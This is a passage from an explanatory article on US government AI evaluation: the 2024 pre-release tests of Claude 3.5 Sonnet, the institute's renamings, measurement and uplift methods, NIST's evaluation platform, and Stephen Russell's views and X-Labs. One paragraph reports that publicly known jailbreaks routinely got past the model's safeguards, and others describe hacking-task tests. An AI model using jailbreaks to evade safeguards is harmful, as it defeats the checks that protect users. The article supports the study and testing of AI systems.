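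The cybersecurity tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must break into a system and find a hidden string of text. The agent had ten attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once, a measure called Pass@10. This is reasonable for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't. It also produces much higher scores than a single attempt would. If an agent has a 10 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

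| Test | Tester | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| 29 cybersecurity tasks at "technical non-expert" level | UK | 90% | 82% |
| 14 cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning models (100% = best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
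| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps are a single task. On the 40 public challenges, the new Claude solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) showed standard errors throughout their technical report. For 13 successes in 40, the standard error is about 7.4 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 18 to 47 percent. At the apprentice level, meant to match someone with one to three years of professional experience, the new Claude led by five tasks to four.

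Public challenges may also have appeared in a model's training data. The British institute reduced this risk by writing 32 of its 47 cybersecurity tasks privately. But outsiders can't easily repeat a test without the questions.

The US institute tested Claude's biology skills with 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks. Claude did significantly worse than human experts at planning DNA cloning, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures. It roughly matched them at reading tables and, with software tools, did slightly better at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. It scored much lower on the sequence questions without those tools, so testing the model alone would have underestimated what a user could do with it. The British institute did not publish its biology results.

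Scoring the human experts also required a judgment, because they could skip questions while the institute required the models to answer every one. To make the comparison fairer, the institute gave the experts the score they would have expected from guessing on each skipped question, such as a quarter of a point for a question with four options.

Both institutes tested the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Publicly known jailbreaks succeeded in most of the American tests, and the British institute found that people could "routinely" get around the safeguards. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, other AI systems had the same weakness, and developers may have further protections that the tests did not cover.

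### What the test could establish

The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. They had limited time with it and expected users to discover better techniques. They had tuned their agents for Claude, which made comparisons with OpenAI's models less reliable. They also spent much less on each task than a human worker would have cost, so a determined user might get better results from the model.

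The biology questions also had a problem with construct validity. They measured skill at ordinary research tasks, but the institute was worried about people using a model to make dangerous pathogens. The institute had not tested models' knowledge of biological weapons. It suggested experiments in which people attempt laboratory work with an AI model's help, which would show more directly how much difference the model makes.

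By Russell's standards, the test was a partial success. The report explains its methods and uncertainty in detail and discloses several corrections the testers made after the full run. But the two institutes mostly tested the model on different tasks, so neither replicated the other's measurements. Their findings on jailbreaks came closest to independent confirmation, because both reached the same conclusion using different sets of attacks.

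NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that the two institutes also jointly tested OpenAI's o1, which came out on December 5, 2024. Testing successive models makes results easier to compare over time, if the tasks and agents don't change too much.

### Depending on the companies

The institute needed a developer's permission to test a model before release. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were the first of their kind, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. A company that disliked the results could restrict access or leave.

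Reich replies that the arrangement suited the companies because they could say "we are not grading our own homework" and might be in a better legal position if one of their models later caused a disaster. He knew of no company that had withdrawn by the time he left. Kelly thought companies wanted to prevent accidents because a serious one could hold back the whole industry.

These incentives better explain why a company would agree to a test than why it would act on a bad result. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release, but NIST's summary mentions no changes Anthropic made in response. The company may have made changes privately, but outsiders had no way to tell. Reich also worried that people would see a test as government approval. He says the staff were "always at pains" to explain that they did not certify models as safe.

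Reich defends having a body without regulatory power on the grounds that laws need technical standards. Legislators could require digital watermarks on AI-generated content, for example, but the law would be useless until experts had worked out how to make them. He also wanted the AI profession to develop its own norms, as biologists had done. After a Chinese researcher used gene editing on human embryos that became twin girls, conferences and journals excluded him. Reich asks audiences to name an AI developer who suffered for breaking a professional norm but no law, and says no one has yet given him an answer. If he's right, companies that ignored the institute's advice in 2024 had little to fear from the institute or their peers.

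The small budget added to these problems. The two institutes acknowledged that longer tests with more resources would have supported firmer conclusions. Kelly responded that her staff could call on experts elsewhere in government, including the intelligence agencies for cybersecurity and the Department of Energy for biological risks. The institute also had leaders on loan from universities, but these loans were temporary, and Reich went back after nine months.

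### Calls for a broader scope

On September 13, 2024, the institute's leaders and staff met academics and civil society groups at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Participants asked for a clearer account of how the institute would carry out its mission, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024). They argued that secrecy about how companies train and test their models would limit the quality of any government evaluation. They also wanted to know how developers used the results when building their next models.

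Many of their criticisms resembled Russell's. One participant said that safety depends on how a model interacts with people and its surroundings, and is not a property of the model itself. The group wanted tests of deployed systems as well as models, and asked the institute to involve anthropologists and other social scientists. Ethnographers could help test models in languages that developers had neglected, where a missed nuance might make a jailbreak easier. The participants also wanted the institute to consider present harms, such as biased language models or failures of AI in water systems.

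The institute had an anthropologist in charge of its vision, but its first published tests barely touched on these questions. In the most relevant exercise, British testers gave the model hints or corrected its course during hacking tasks to find out how little human help it needed to succeed. This measured how a person can make a model more capable. Answering Russell's question about how a model changes the people who use it would have required studies of actual users.

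Kelly's division of labour partly justifies this choice, since other agencies could deal with bias in lending or hiring. The institute's small staff also had to set priorities, and the government had expertise on weapons and cyberattacks that companies lacked. Reich adds a political explanation. He believes that advocates of AI safety won officials' attention by demonstrating biological risks, after warnings about human extinction had failed, and that policy then kept the same focus. He thought the focus on national security was useful to the institute because a Trump administration would have as much reason as Biden's to worry about biological weapons.

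## Government AI measurement and Russell's views since 2025

After Donald Trump took office again in January 2025, his administration kept the institute but renamed it twice. The institute's staff and other parts of NIST have since published model tests, draft guidance and research questions that are directly relevant to Russell's argument for a mature science. His successors did this work, and he had no known part in it.

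### From AISI to CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" introduced "under the guise of national security" and promised that they would no longer limit innovators, although the institute had never had the power to regulate.

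The statement gave CAISI six duties, some of which were a clear change of direction. CAISI would compare American AI with that of "adversary" countries and look for back doors and foreign influence in the adversaries' systems. It would also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. The list doesn't mention safety. It also leaves out research into why models produce particular outputs, which had been part of the 2024 Strategic Vision.

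The testing programme changed much less. CAISI stayed inside NIST and would still make voluntary agreements with developers, write guidance and test models for dangers involving cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. Both readings fit the list of duties, since the tests continued but the reasons for them changed.

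CAISI has since assessed several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to NIST's list of updates. Both have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. CAISI therefore didn't need the developers' permission, and other laboratories can test the same models. CAISI still depends on agreements to test closed American models. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department announced renegotiated agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

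### Why US agencies write "super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies to agencies' websites, reports and other official communications but doesn't change existing laws, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump called the new term much more accurate, saying, "It's not artificial, it's super," as quoted in Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

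CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties in nearly the same words as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

Outside government, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. When CAISSI writes about testing "SI systems", it means AI systems in general, without claiming that they have reached that level. According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. A week after that deadline, Giella found that the term was still causing confusion and some agencies still wrote "AI".

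### Open questions in measurement

CAISI staff members Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone show that the measurements are valid. They list open questions about designing tests, interpreting the results and measuring AI in real use.

In their example of construct validity, a developer may say that its model is good at mathematical reasoning when a benchmark has measured only how often the model answers maths problems correctly. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 competition problems right. If testers rewrote each problem with different names and numbers and the score fell to 65, memorisation would probably explain much of the original result.

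If the score stayed at 90, the testers would still have to look at how the model reached its answers. It might have worked out a few small cases, spotted a pattern and guessed that it continued, which can earn full marks on a test that checks only the final number. To separate guessing from reasoning, they could ask the model to find the error in a false proof, or give it a problem with too little information and see whether it notices. The original score could also be too low, for instance if the marking software rejected correct answers because of their format. If these checks all agreed, the claim about reasoning would be much stronger, though only for the kinds of mathematics in the test.

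A more modest claim is that the model would do equally well on similar problems. NIST published statistical advice about this in early 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, the advice distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the expected score on the wider population of similar questions.

Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have very different uncertainties. If a model always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right and fails the other 20, ten runs would give 80 percent every time, so its benchmark accuracy is known exactly. But a different sample of 100 questions could easily have been harder or easier, so the standard error for generalized accuracy is still 4 percentage points. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 answers as independent would wrongly report about 1.3 points. NIST recommends considering statistical models that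 estimate each question's difficulty separately from the AI's ability, which can avoid this mistake if the evaluator specifies them correctly.

### High scores and unreliable models

Keller and colleagues also ask how testers can distinguish a model's best or worst performance from its average reliability. Suppose a model answers 97 percent of easy questions correctly on a single try. If the testers then write five versions of each question and give credit only when the model gets all five right, its score might fall to 86 percent.

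If a model has an independent 97 percent chance of answering each version of a question correctly, its chance of getting five versions right is 0.97⁵, or about 86 percent. If it always failed the same 3 percent of questions and always answered the rest correctly, its score would stay at 97 percent however often the testers asked. A lower score on the stricter test would therefore mean that some of the model's errors depended on the particular attempt or wording.

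Which score is more useful depends on the purpose of the test. In the 2024 hacking tests, one success in ten attempts was enough, because an attacker can keep trying. A hospital that uses a model to read charts needs it to be right every time. The cause of the errors also affects construct validity, because a model that misreads a diagram may fail a reasoning question even though its reasoning was sound.

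### Measuring how much AI helps people

On November 24, 2026, CAISI released a draft on evaluating uplift, the improvement in people's performance at a task when they use AI. CAISI will accept comments on the draft until February 22, 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating AI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The institute's 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already suggested experiments to measure uplift.

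Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised trial. Suppose they assign 100 volunteers at random to two equal groups and give a model to only one group. If 30 people succeed with the model and 20 succeed without it, the estimated uplift is 20 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 39, so the true effect could plausibly be trivial or very large. Larger trials cost more and take longer, and the developer may have replaced the model before the results come out.

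The estimate also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. A model may help people a lot if they would otherwise have only a textbook, but little if they already have a search engine or an older model. Keller and colleagues list the choice of baseline among their open questions.

Uplift trials observe people as well as models, so they are closer than ordinary benchmarks to what Russell called AI in the Wild. But they usually measure what people can do with AI. To learn how AI affects its users, researchers would have to test them again later without it and follow them outside the laboratory.

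### NIST's evaluation platform

Another part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on July 27, 2026. Outside organisations supply private datasets, each with a task, and developers volunteer models, which NIST tests on those datasets. According to NIST (2026), developers can't train their models on the data because NIST keeps it isolated. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

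The platform started with three tests and results from one model. NIST hopes to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks and plans to publish each score with a measure of uncertainty, according to its road map for AITE (2026). NIST warns in its *FAQs* that readers should not expect a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks. This caution is unusual for a public leaderboard, and it is justified because the platform has so few tests.

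Because the data is private, outsiders can't inspect the questions to judge whether they measure the right thing, and have to trust NIST and the organisation that supplied the data. The first AITE tasks measure how well models do useful work, although Defense One called AITE a vehicle for safety analysis. The "public safety" task is about events in video and has little to do with whether the model itself is dangerous.

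### Evaluation in 2026 and Russell's hallmarks

Russell said in 2023 that AI safety had very little of what makes a science mature. The field now has several draft standards. CAISI's voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks covers how to choose a test, run it and report the results. When CAISI released the guidance in January 2026, however, it said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In August, NIST followed with a draft four-stage framework, also voluntary, that helps organisations build their own evaluations, as described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Tailored tests can suit a particular use better, but they make results harder to compare.

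In February 2026, the network of government bodies that the institute helped launch in 2024 published a list of agreed practices for automated evaluations, along with questions its members had not settled. The network used to describe its members as AI safety institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026).

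The network is also evidence of a community of practice, as is a consortium in NIST's list of updates that has six task groups on AI measurement and evaluation. Common infrastructure is at an earlier stage. According to NIST, besides AITE, CAISI has an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit whose software is meant to let evaluators work while developers and data owners keep their material secure.

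Confirmatory evidence is much weaker. Navaie's 2026 pilot study found no independent replications cited in ten safety papers. CAISI's tests of open-weight models are easier for others to check, but secrecy may make replication harder elsewhere. One of Trump's executive orders calls for classified benchmarks, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. There may be good reasons to keep a test of hacking ability from hackers, but classifying it also keeps most scientists from finding its mistakes.

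Theory has probably advanced least. Keller and colleagues still ask how well tests before release predict a model's risks and effects afterwards. Russell's periodic table for AI would have to show how well they do, and nobody has yet produced anything close to such a table.

Government AI measurement has some influence on policy, but it is limited. Companies still submit models for testing voluntarily. An agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, may give the tests more force, because the government can refuse to buy a model that does badly. Some outsiders want NIST to do much more. Ylli Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, says in its *A New Endless Frontier* (2026) that NIST should become the country's hub for AI measurement and standards.

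### Russell's views after leaving the institute

Russell and Rob Reich discussed their time at the institute in an online event, *Inside the Guardrails*. It probably took place in 2025, because its notice describes both men as former staff but Russell as still working at USC. The organisers promised a discussion of the practical difficulties of AI governance, the state of American policy and how Russell's background in anthropology had informed his work. They also presented the two men's temporary moves from universities into government as a model for sharing expertise. The notice reflects the organisers' views and isn't evidence of what Russell said.

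Russell's clearest recent statement is an interview published on December 1, 2026, by Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*. He appeared with Erwin Gianchandani, who leads the technology directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF). Russell listed "what is now known as CAISSI" among the institutions he had helped to found.

"What's coming with superintelligence is anybody's guess," Russell said. He may have meant AI that surpasses people, or he may have been using the government's new word for AI in general. He argued that government should respond to the uncertainty by trying many things, as biology does. Optimising works when people know exactly what they want to build, but it can leave them fragile if the world changes. He wanted more "variance" in how government funds research, so that different kinds of institutions would already exist when the country needed them.

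This is consistent with his earlier refusal to forecast how AI would turn out. But in 2023 he wanted AI safety researchers to converge on common methods and standards, and in 2026 he wanted science funders to diversify. The two recommendations can fit together, because a government that tries many ways of organising research needs an agreed way to tell which ones worked. SCORE had a similar structure, with several teams making competing predictions that were to be tested by the same replications. Russell didn't make this connection in the interview.

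The comparison with biology also has limits. Most variations that arise in evolution are lost, and the process can take millions of years. A public agency has to decide which projects to end, often while the people running them are asking for more time.

### X-Labs and its critics

X-Labs, the $1.5 billion NSF initiative Russell leads, puts his view of government's role into practice. NSF launched it in May 2026 and plans to spend the money over about a decade on independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs, who receive funding as they reach agreed milestones. Russell told Ruiz that he had long wondered whether government could "bet on teams rather than bet on projects". An X-Lab has more freedom to change its plans than a team with a conventional grant, which pays for a project already described in detail, so NSF has to rely more on its judgment of the people.

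Each team begins with a "phase zero" of about nine months to make some technical progress and work out how to organise itself. Russell borrowed a DARPA phrase for the goal, "Take us from disbelief to doubt", and added that "hope is not a management strategy". Phase zero therefore limits the risk of backing the wrong people, although nine months may be too short to show whether an ambitious idea will work.

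Neal Lane, a former NSF director and presidential science adviser, criticised the initiative that summer. Physics World reported his objection in *National Science Foundation's X-Labs initiative draws fire as 'terrible idea'* (2026). Eleven days later the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, defended X-Labs in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*. It argued that the initiative would build on focused research organisations, which are independent teams set up to solve a particular scientific problem. It said these teams had shown they could create the basic infrastructure for entire new fields.

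The federation had published a proposal for focused research organisations, so it was defending an idea it had helped to promote. X-Labs is too new to settle the argument. Seemay Chou, a supporter of new research institutions who co-founded the research company Arcadia Science, has been more cautious about the evidence. She said in the Federation of American Scientists' *Experimenting with Science and Structure in Government* (2026) that there wasn't yet enough information to know whether most of the experiments begun in the past decade had fully succeeded, though she still thought this was the most important time to try more.

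Russell considered shared infrastructure a hallmark of a mature science, so an X-Lab could in principle build better tools for testing AI. But none of the three topics NSF announced in September 2026 is about AI evaluation or safety. They are AI for physical systems, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics". Teams working on the first will presumably have to test what they build, but better testing is not that topic's stated aim.
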